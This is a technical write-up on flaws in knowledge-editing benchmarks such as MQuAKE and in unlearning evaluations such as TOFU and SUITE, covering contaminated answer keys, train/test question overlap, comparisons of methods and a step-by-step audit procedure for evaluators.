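These counts are upper limits on the number of wrong answers in the key, because the auditors flagged a case whenever another case edited one of its unedited links, even if the final answer stayed the same. For example, "Asia" would still have been right if case 482 had made Haasan a citizen of Japan. One of their experiments suggests that this matters. With 100 cases edited, a method called GWalk gave the expected answer to 45.7% of the unedited cases, although only about 31% of them were free of contamination. When GWalk gave the expected answer to a contaminated case, either it missed the edit or the edit made no difference to the answer.

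In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found 998 cases, apparently the same ones, whose listed answers were wrong when all 3,000 cases were edited. They removed these cases to make a smaller benchmark, MQuAKE-2002. With GPT-3.5 and all the edits in memory, MeLLo's score rose from 20.0% on the full set to 25.1% on the smaller one, and the score of their own method, DeepEdit, rose from 38.0% to 53.7%. If each method answered the other 2,002 cases the same way on both versions, MeLLo had received credit for about 10% of the removed cases and DeepEdit for only 7%, so the better method did worse on the faulty cases. This estimate is rough because removing cases also removes their edits, which makes retrieval easier.

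### Scoring only the edited cases

The original protocol would not have penalised the answer "North America" in the Haasan example, because Zhong, Wu and colleagues asked only the questions whose cases they had edited. Edited cases therefore could not affect the scores of unedited ones, but collisions between edited cases remained.

Restricting the test to edited cases also prevented it from detecting damage to knowledge that nobody had edited. The auditors give the example of a question about the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated. No edit applies, and the model correctly identifies the country as India. MeLLo nevertheless retrieves an edit stating that Carnatic music was created in Poland, and the model then looks for Poland's capital.

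An evaluation that tests only questions about edited facts can miss large damage to other facts. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to write the same edit into six layers of GPT-J instead of one. Accuracy on edited two-hop questions from MQuAKE rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the neighbourhood score on CounterFact, which tests facts that should not change, fell from 76.3 to 17.0.

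Adding unedited cases without correcting the answer key can also mislead. Wang and colleagues tested DeepEdit on the original MQuAKE questions with only edits from other cases in its memory. GPT-3.5 scored 55.7% without editing and 55.5% with DeepEdit, which they interpret as almost no damage. But the auditors' counts suggest that edits from other cases should have changed many of the answers. Unless the test also excluded every edit to the facts each question relies on, a stable score would mean that DeepEdit had ignored edits it should have applied.

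### Questions with missing links, duplicates and conflicts

Some MQuAKE questions leave out part of the chain of facts they are supposed to test. In case 546, the chain goes from Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three versions of the question ask for Mohler's own religion. An edit that changes his employer also changes the expected answer, even though none of the three versions refers to the employer.

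The auditors found this fault in 672 cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K, 2,830 in MQuAKE-CF and 233 in MQuAKE-T. They counted a case only if all three versions of the question omitted some of the information. Their program searched for listed synonyms of each relation, so it may have flagged some complete questions with unusual wording.

Duplicates were much rarer, with 47 in the full counterfactual set and four in each of the other two sets. Direct conflicts between edits were rarer still. In MQuAKE-CF-3K, one case changes the Ford Mustang's producer to Nintendo and two others change it to Fiat, so no single answer is correct for all three.

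### Changing the edits to fit the answer key

The auditors permanently fixed the simpler faults by having Llama-3.1-405B rewrite every question, removing the duplicates, and changing minority edits to match the majority. Contamination is harder to fix because it depends on which cases the evaluator chooses to edit.

They kept the answer key fixed and changed which edits were in memory for each question. Before each question, a program checks every link that the question's case leaves unedited. If another case edits that link, the program temporarily removes the edit from the method's memory. For the question about Haasan's continent, it removes the edit that made him an American citizen, so "Asia" is correct again. It restores the edit for the question about his country's capital. The program removes at most one edit per link, out of the thousands in memory.

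An evaluator could instead recalculate each answer with all the edits applied, which would change the correct answer for case 126 to "North America". The method would then use one memory for every question, as a deployed system would. But the new chain of facts might include one that the model can't produce or that Wikidata lacks. Masking avoids that problem, although the evaluation then no longer tests whether a system applies one set of edits consistently to related questions.

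Masking also works only for methods that store edits outside the model, because a method that changes weights would have to edit the model again for each question. For methods that change weights, the auditors provide MQuAKE-Remastered-CF-6334, a subset of 6,334 cases that don't affect one another when all are edited.

Selecting cases this way makes the test depend more on combining edits with one another and less on combining an edit with what the model already knew. The subset keeps all 3,668 cases in which every link has its own edit, because no other case can contaminate them. These cases make up 58% of the subset, compared with 40% of the corrected full set. The subset includes none of the 441 four-link cases with a single edit.

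The auditors measured the effect of each repair on MQuAKE-CF-3K, using GWalk with Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy over all 3,000 cases, both edited and unedited.

| Fault repaired | 100 edited | 1,000 edited | 3,000 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the main faults | 45.5% | 42.7% | 39.6% |
| Edited cases affecting each other | 46.8% | 53.3% | 71.4% |
| Edited cases affecting unedited ones | 71.2% | 61.7% | 39.9% |
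| Missing information | 49.3% | 47.2% | 45.1% |
| All | 76.8% | 75.0% | 71.5% |

Each kind of contamination matters most where it is most common. With all 3,000 cases edited, stopping them from affecting each other raised GWalk's accuracy by 31.8 percentage points, surprisingly close to the maximum of 33.3 points possible from repairing 998 cases. GWalk must therefore have answered at least 96% of the repaired cases correctly, compared with at most 59% of the others. The repaired cases may depend on easy facts such as capitals and continents, but the auditors do not explain the difference.

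### Did the ranking of methods change?

The auditors ran only two methods on both the old and the corrected data, and their order stayed the same. With Vicuna-7B, an open model, the scores were:

| Method | CF-3K, original | CF-3K, corrected | T, original | T, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4% | 14.6% | 30.8% | 44.4% |
| GWalk | 36.1% | 57.4% | 46.4% | 54.9% |

The comparison used edits to 1,000 cases in CF-3K and all the cases in T. The correction increased GWalk's lead from about 22 to 43 points on CF-3K but reduced it from 16 to 11 on T. It can considerably change the apparent size of a lead, but there is no evidence yet that it reverses one.

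Contamination can't explain the gains on MQuAKE-T, because it affects only one case when all are edited. Repairing the 233 incomplete questions could add at most 12.5 points, but MeLLo gained 13.5, so some of the increase probably comes from the new wording of questions that were already complete. Scores also depend on how researchers run a method. Zhong, Wu and colleagues report 51.3% for MeLLo with Vicuna-7B on the original MQuAKE-T with all cases edited. That is about 20 points more than the auditors got, a larger difference than the correction made.

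For other methods, only corrected scores are available, and their ranking varies with the model. When all 3,000 cases in the corrected CF-3K were edited, MeLLo scored 23.1%, DeepEdit 5.4% and GWalk 66.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3-8B, MeLLo scored 2.3%, DeepEdit 12.6% and GWalk 70.6%. The auditors attribute many of the near-zero scores to models that did not follow the format of the examples in the prompt, so those scores are weak evidence of how well the editing idea works.

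### Methods that depend on the dataset

The auditors suspect that some methods benefit from peculiarities of MQuAKE. RAE and GLAME look up facts in Wikidata, which is also the source of the benchmark's questions. PokeMQA trains some of its components on the 6,218 cases in MQuAKE-CF that are not in CF-3K, then tests on CF-3K. Because there are only 37 relations, the training and test cases have much in common, and edits in one group can contradict answers in the other.

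The auditors leave open whether these choices give an advantage, but their results offer some evidence about PokeMQA. On the 6,334-case subset with Vicuna-7B, it scored 30.8% on edited training cases and 3.3% on edited test cases, a drop by a factor of more than nine. The test cases may be harder, since GWalk, which has no training stage, also scored lower on them, as did MeLLo. But their scores fell only by factors of 1.4 and 1.7, so much of PokeMQA's success seems to depend on the cases it trained on.

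GWalk is the auditors' own method. It stores edits as triples in a graph, not as sentences, and answers a question in these steps:

1. The model extracts the starting entity and lists the relations that the question follows.
2. GWalk looks for the entity among the subjects of the stored edits, and then for the relation among that subject's facts. Both must be similar enough to pass a threshold.
3. If it finds a match, it uses the edited object. Otherwise it keeps the model's own answer.
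4. The result becomes the subject of the next step.

In one case, an edit makes Parag Agrawal Twitter's chief executive, and the question asks for the chief executive's citizenship. MeLLo retrieves a sentence about Steve Jobs running CBS, which resembles the question but is irrelevant, and the model continues with Elon Musk. GWalk looks for Twitter first and finds Agrawal.

GWalk needs neither Wikidata nor training cases. But the auditors' claim that it exploits nothing unique to MQuAKE deserves some caution, because every question in the benchmark comes from a chain of triples and GWalk turns questions back into such chains. The auditors acknowledge that some facts don't fit this form, such as which Marvel actor's first and last names start with the same letter. GWalk also did well on RippleEdits, but that benchmark represents its edits as triples too.

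RippleEdits originally tested one edit at a time, so its cases could not interfere with each other. When the auditors put many of its edits in memory together, they had to repair 120 contaminated cases in the part about recent facts and four in the other two parts. Evaluators who batch cases designed for separate use should therefore check them again.

### Which version researchers use

Zhong, Wu and colleagues replaced their 3,000-case subset in September 2024, after the auditors reported the problem. The new version, MQuAKE-CF-3K-v2, removes conflicting edits and collisions between edited cases. These fixes are adequate if an evaluator scores only edited cases, but if unedited cases count too, editing 1,000 cases still affects 1,591 of the other 2,000. The new version also has 17 duplicates, 633 questions with missing information, and 729 four-link cases, down from 1,000 in the original.

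Recent work does not always use the auditors' version. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,000 cases with one edit each from what it calls MQuAKE-CF-v2. It applies the edits one after another to the same model, so its scores could be affected by the collisions between cases that the 2024 revision was meant to remove. A study by He and colleagues uses a curated subset of 599 two-hop cases with one edit each and tests each hop separately. Two papers are too few to establish common practice, but they show that the name "MQuAKE" alone does not identify a test. A reader comparing two scores also needs to know the version, how many cases were edited together and whether unedited cases counted toward the score.

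## Keeping training and test questions apart on both sides

If a method trains the model on retain questions and the evaluator then asks the same questions, the score partly measures what the model has just learned. Suppose the company removing Edda Marlow's profile puts 100 questions about other musicians into the retain loss. The original model could answer 30 of them. After unlearning, the model answers 75 because the training supplied the answers. The evaluator reports that retained knowledge has more than doubled, but the model may have lost half of what it knew about musicians those questions don't cover.

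TOFU takes its main group of retain questions from its retain corpus, so its training and test questions overlap. Rewording the questions doesn't remove the overlap, because the model has learned the facts as well as the wording.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, measured the effect. They made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked the model about five related subjects, such as the Columbia disaster and the Apollo 13 mission. Some questions reworded items from the retain data, and others asked for new facts about the same subjects.

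| Method | What the retain loss teaches | Reworded training questions (%) | New questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| NPO | Correct answers | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| PDU | Correct answers | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| Gradient difference | Correct answers | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| JensUn | The original model's behaviour | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| RMU | The original model's behaviour | 26.1 | 37.6 |
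| JensUn++ | The original model's behaviour | 24.1 | 32.0 |

PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn++ is a new version of JensUn by Peleg and colleagues. NPO gained 49 points on the questions it had trained on and lost 15 on the new ones. The three methods that score highest on reused questions score lowest on new ones, so reuse can reverse a ranking. Reuse favours methods that teach the correct answers, because a method that only keeps the model close to its original behaviour should not improve its score on questions the original model got wrong.

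The models in this table were trained on LKF*, which Peleg and colleagues built from their own questions to imitate Singh and colleagues' LKF dataset. Peleg and colleagues say that LKF tests retention with reworded training questions. The revised LKF uses different events for training and testing, so this criticism seems to apply only to the original version.

Bushipaka and colleagues avoided this overlap by using a separate test set of 738 questions, some of them about people left out of the retain data. Before unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on every question, including the test questions, so that it could already give the answers that unlearning might remove.

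### How SUITE divides its questions

A method usually trains on the facts it should remove, so the forget questions in training and testing share facts but should differ in wording. Retain questions in the test should ask about facts that were not in training, because a model knows far more than any retain data can cover. Peleg and colleagues call this an asymmetric generalisation problem and built SUITE, a collection of training and test questions, around it.

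SUITE has four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each, the language model Gemini-3-Pro listed 25 facts, and the researchers checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Three questions ask about each fact:

| Type | Example | Used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | Yes |
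| Reverse | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Yes |
| Indirect | After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? | No |

Each question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini-3-Pro wrote the test variants, which makes it harder for a method to succeed by reacting to one model's style. The test presents each variant with and without three retain questions before it. In total, the test uses about 90 prompts per fact, and under worst-case scoring a correct answer to any one of them counts as a leak.

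The retain questions fall into four groups:

- Semantic questions cover 16 tiers, meant to run from the closest subjects to the most distant. Tier 0 is the shuttle Challenger apart from the disaster, including the year of its first flight. Tier 1 is the Columbia disaster, tier 8 the Hindenburg and tier 15 the International Space Station. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test.
- Syntactic controls keep the wording of a forget question and change its subject, as in "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?"
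- Lexical questions use a word from the forget topic in another sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench.
- General questions ask, for example, when Julius Caesar died.

The scores imply 650 retain questions in the Challenger test: 400 semantic, 100 syntactic, 50 lexical and 100 general.

### Results with narrow and broad training data

LKF* contains only direct forget questions and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. Peleg and colleagues trained models with each method, once on LKF* and once on SUITE, then ran SUITE's test on all of them. In each cell below, the LKF* result comes first. The first three columns give the percentage of facts revealed, and the last gives average accuracy on the retain questions.

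| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 → 12 | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 4 → 8 | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

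After training with RMU on LKF*, the model revealed one of the 25 facts when asked direct questions, 20 once the evaluation included indirect questions, and all 25 when asked reverse questions. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would have counted RMU among the successful methods.

The indirect questions are better evidence than the reverse ones. All the reverse questions for a topic have the same answer, here Challenger, so a score of 100% may reflect one surviving association rather than 25 separate facts. The answer is also easy to guess, since only two space shuttles were lost. For many facts, a retrained model would probably name Challenger in response to at least one of the 30 prompts, so the ideal reverse score is well above zero.

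On the retain side, gradient difference trained on LKF* lowered accuracy on the syntactic controls from 36% to 6%. Accuracy on general questions fell from 86% to 64%, so general damage explains only part of the drop on the controls. Every method lowered accuracy on the tier 0 questions, from 44% in the original model to 16% at best and to zero for four of the six methods. LKF* has no retain questions about the shuttle outside the disaster, so the training data had no examples of related shuttle facts to keep.

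This failure barely changes the retain average because only 25 of the 650 questions are from Tier 0. The original model answered 11 of those 25 correctly, and getting all 11 wrong lowers the average by 1.7 points.

SUITE's training data reduced leakage for most methods and roughly doubled the retain score of gradient difference. Peleg and colleagues report that forgetting and retention both improved for every method except RMU, but NPO's retain score fell by one point and RMU's rose by three.

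Much of the improvement in forgetting comes from reverse questions, which SUITE includes in training and LKF* leaves out. Indirect questions allow a fairer comparison because neither includes them in training. With LKF*, indirect questions exposed another 12% of facts for each of gradient difference, NPO and PDU. With SUITE, they exposed no additional facts for gradient difference, another 4% for NPO and another 8% for PDU.

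Part of the benefit comes from how the researchers paired the data. They matched each retain question with a forget question in the same format, and each syntactic control with the forget question it imitates. Without this pairing, gradient difference trained on SUITE leaked 40% of the facts, more than the 16% it leaked overall after training on LKF*. NPO leaked 28% without pairing and 12% with it.

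The choice of settings favours SUITE too. Peleg and colleagues tuned the LKF* runs on LKF*'s narrower test, but tuned the SUITE runs on the same Challenger scores that they report. Those scores are sensitive to the settings. With gradient difference, the share of facts leaked was 68%, 0%, 4% and 60% when the weight on the retain loss was 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, respectively. This irregular pattern suggests that chance also affects the scores, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

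It is less clear which retain questions matter most. Peleg and colleagues call lexical questions essential in training, yet JensUn++ scored higher on the lexical test without them (68%) than with them (62%). The researchers suggest that tier 0 already supplies the same words. Removing the syntactic controls lowered the retain average by two points, more than removing any other single group they tested.

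### Why RMU did not improve

After RMU training on LKF*, the model gave gibberish answers to all ten lexical questions containing the word "Challenger", including one about the car of that name. When the word was in lowercase, its answers were readable, though often wrong. The model seems to have learned to react to one token. That would explain RMU's other results, because direct questions contain the name, while indirect and reverse questions don't. The model behaved much like the name filter that passes TOFU.

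SUITE's data includes reverse questions that omit the name, so it is harder to explain why this data didn't help. Without the name, forget and retain questions about shuttles contain much the same words, so the method may have no simple cue for telling them apart. Peleg and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. At the highest learning rate tested, the model still revealed 76% of the facts after RMU, while its accuracy fell to 18.8% on retain questions and to 23.5% on MMLU, which is about the level of guessing. RMU failed with the settings and data tested, but other versions of the method might work.

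### JensUn++ and the other topics

JensUn++ trains the model to give a complete refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." In half of the training examples, the refusal starts immediately. In the other half, part of the old answer comes before the refusal, and the model learns to prefer the refusal's first word at every step of that partial answer. When the researchers removed these partial answers, the model leaked 48% of the Challenger facts on new prompts, even though its training loss had fallen below one millionth.

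The method also balances the two goals during training:

total loss = λ_f × α × forget loss + λ_r × retain loss

α = size of the retain gradient / (size of the forget gradient + a small constant)

The λ terms are fixed weights. The gradients measure how strongly each loss pushes on the model's output scores, so α keeps the forget loss from overwhelming the retain loss at the start.

Peleg and colleagues tested the new method, JensUn++, on all four topics with Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-9B. Its clearest advantage over JensUn was that its refusals made sense. When the models forgot one topic after another, between 73% and 92% of their responses to forget questions were gibberish with JensUn, and none were with JensUn++. The three models leaked 14%, 4% and 2% of the facts with JensUn, and 3% each with JensUn++. When they forgot all the topics at once, they leaked 8%, 20% and 4%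 with JensUn, and 8%, 0% and 10% with JensUn++.

Further training on SUITE's retain data, which contains none of the forget facts, brought back 23% of them in Ministral, so its earlier score of zero did not mean that the facts were gone.

Results on Challenger also predicted results on other topics poorly. With settings chosen on Challenger, gradient difference leaked none of the Challenger facts in the sequential test on Llama, but 76% of the Salem facts. NPO leaked 20% of the Challenger facts and 80% of the Salem facts.

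### What 25 facts can show

Suppose a method leaks a proportion p of a large group of facts. If the test facts are an independent random sample of n from that group, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 facts the bound is 11.3%, so a model with zero leaks on the Challenger test could still have a leak rate of about one in nine. With 100 facts the bound falls to 3.0%, and an evaluator needs 299 facts to reach 1%. Using more wordings makes the test of each fact stricter, but n stays at 25 even with 90 prompts per fact.

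The true uncertainty is larger because Gemini-3-Pro chose the facts, so they aren't a random sample, and facts about one event may survive or disappear together. In the sequential test on Llama, all three facts that leaked after unlearning with JensUn++ concerned Britney Spears, so treating the four topics as 100 independent facts would overstate the precision. The bound also applies only to facts like those used in unlearning. SUITE never tests facts about the disaster outside the forget data, so it can't show whether a method has removed the topic or only the 25 listed facts.

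The retain test has a different weakness, because Llama answered only 51% of the questions correctly before unlearning. On the syntactic controls it scored 36%, which means it already got about 64 of the 100 questions wrong, and those can't show a loss. The score could also stay the same if the model lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. An evaluator can check for this by reporting results separately for the questions the original model got right. Results for small groups of questions need particular caution, because a few answers can change the score a lot. For example, JensUn++'s fall from 44% to 36% on tier 0 is a difference of two answers.

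Some of the difficulty may come from poor questions. The prompt for writing syntactic controls says that "maiden voyage" is not a valid answer to a question about a voyage's official designation, but its worked example gives that answer to such a question about the Titanic.

Scores in different tiers can't show on their own how damage changes with distance, because the difficulty of the questions changes too. The original Llama scored 33.2% on tiers 1 to 10 and 64.8% on tiers 11 to 15. The order of the tiers is also debatable. Chernobyl and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge are ranked closer to the Challenger disaster than the Hubble telescope's launch is, although a shuttle carried Hubble into orbit.

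The grading adds some uncertainty. SUITE uses a Qwen model as its judge, but for the forget and retain questions, Peleg and colleagues rely on Singh and colleagues' human check of verdicts by a Gemini model. Their own human check covers gibberish and general response quality. The judge is also instructed to count a refusal followed by the right answer as a leak on forget questions and as lost knowledge on retain questions.

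These results also call for caution because the same researchers designed both the test and the method that does best on it, JensUn++. They used pairing with the other methods too, but only JensUn++ was trained on retain examples with refused forget questions in their context, a format that resembles the test's mixed prompts. This concern applies less to the findings about reused questions and RMU, which involve other people's methods and a weakness in a dataset that three of the same researchers had helped to create.

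### An audit for a new or existing test

The steps below also work for an existing benchmark, except that the evaluator sorts its questions into groups instead of writing new ones. In the example, the evaluator takes five facts from the profile of Marlow.

| Fact in the profile | Related text in the retain corpus | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Bergen | A town history lists her as a native | Shared |
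| She studied under Tomas Reyl | None | Unique |
| She won a national prize in 1990 | An article says that she won it in 2003 | Unique |
| She plays a cello made in 1762 | A review says that E. M. Lind plays it | Shared |
| She was born in 1961 | None | Unique |

1. List every fact in the forget corpus, the retain data and the test questions, with one detail per fact, and give each fact a number. "Who taught Edda Marlow?" and "Which cellist did Tomas Reyl teach?" get the same number.
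2. Collect all the names for each person, place and work, and replace them with one standard name. Marlow performs as E. M. Lind. Unless the evaluator knows this, the fact about her cello looks unique.
3. Mark the facts that the retain corpus states or implies. Keep dates and other qualifications, so that the prizes of 1990 and 2003 stay separate. Exact matching of triples, as in LUCID, can suggest candidates, but someone should read the passages. In a test of knowledge editing, also mark every answer that another edit would change.
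4. Divide the retain facts between training and testing before writing any variants, and keep all the wordings of a fact on the same side. Reserve some people entirely for the test. If the goal is to forget a whole person or topic, leave some target facts out of the unlearning data as well, to see whether forgetting extends to them.
5. Write direct, reverse and indirect questions, using different people or models for the training and test versions. Have a reader check that each question has one answer and doesn't give it away.
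6. Replace names, dates and other entities with placeholders, then compare the test questions with both kinds of training question. Record whether each template appeared in the forget data, the retain data, both or neither. Edit distance can find likely matches, but no threshold can settle every case.
7. Search for near-paraphrases that the template comparison missed. For each test question and its answer, retrieve the five closest training items by shared words and the five closest by embedding, and read them. "When was Marlow's debut?" and "In what year did she first play in public?" have different templates but ask for the same fact. If one is in the retain data, the other can't serve as a new retain question. If a forget question nearly repeats a training question, report it under trained wording.
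8. Give every question to the original model, the unlearned model and, where possible, a retrained one. Report each type of overlap separately, with the number of facts and the upper bound for any score of zero. For retain questions, add the share of the original model's correct answers that survived.

The report might look like the table below, which gives invented percentages of correct answers for a batch of removal requests that includes Marlow's.

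| Question type | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique target facts, trained wording | 90 | 8 | 5 |
| Unique target facts, new wording | 88 | 8 | 20 |
| Unique target facts, indirect questions | 60 | 15 | 40 |
| Shared facts | 92 | 90 | 45 |
| Same people, other retained facts | 80 | 79 | 50 |
| Other people, same templates | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| Unrelated facts | 70 | 70 | 70 |

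In the rows for new wording and indirect questions, the unlearned model answers many more questions than the retrained one, which shows under-forgetting. The method has also damaged shared facts and other knowledge about the same people much more than answers that only share a template. An evaluator who reported only the top and bottom rows would find almost no leakage and no damage.

When no retrained model exists, the original model's scores on retained facts still show how much knowledge could be lost. A retrained model's scores on target facts are harder to replace, but testing a similar model whose training ended before the profile appeared can show how often a model answers correctly by guessing or from other sources.
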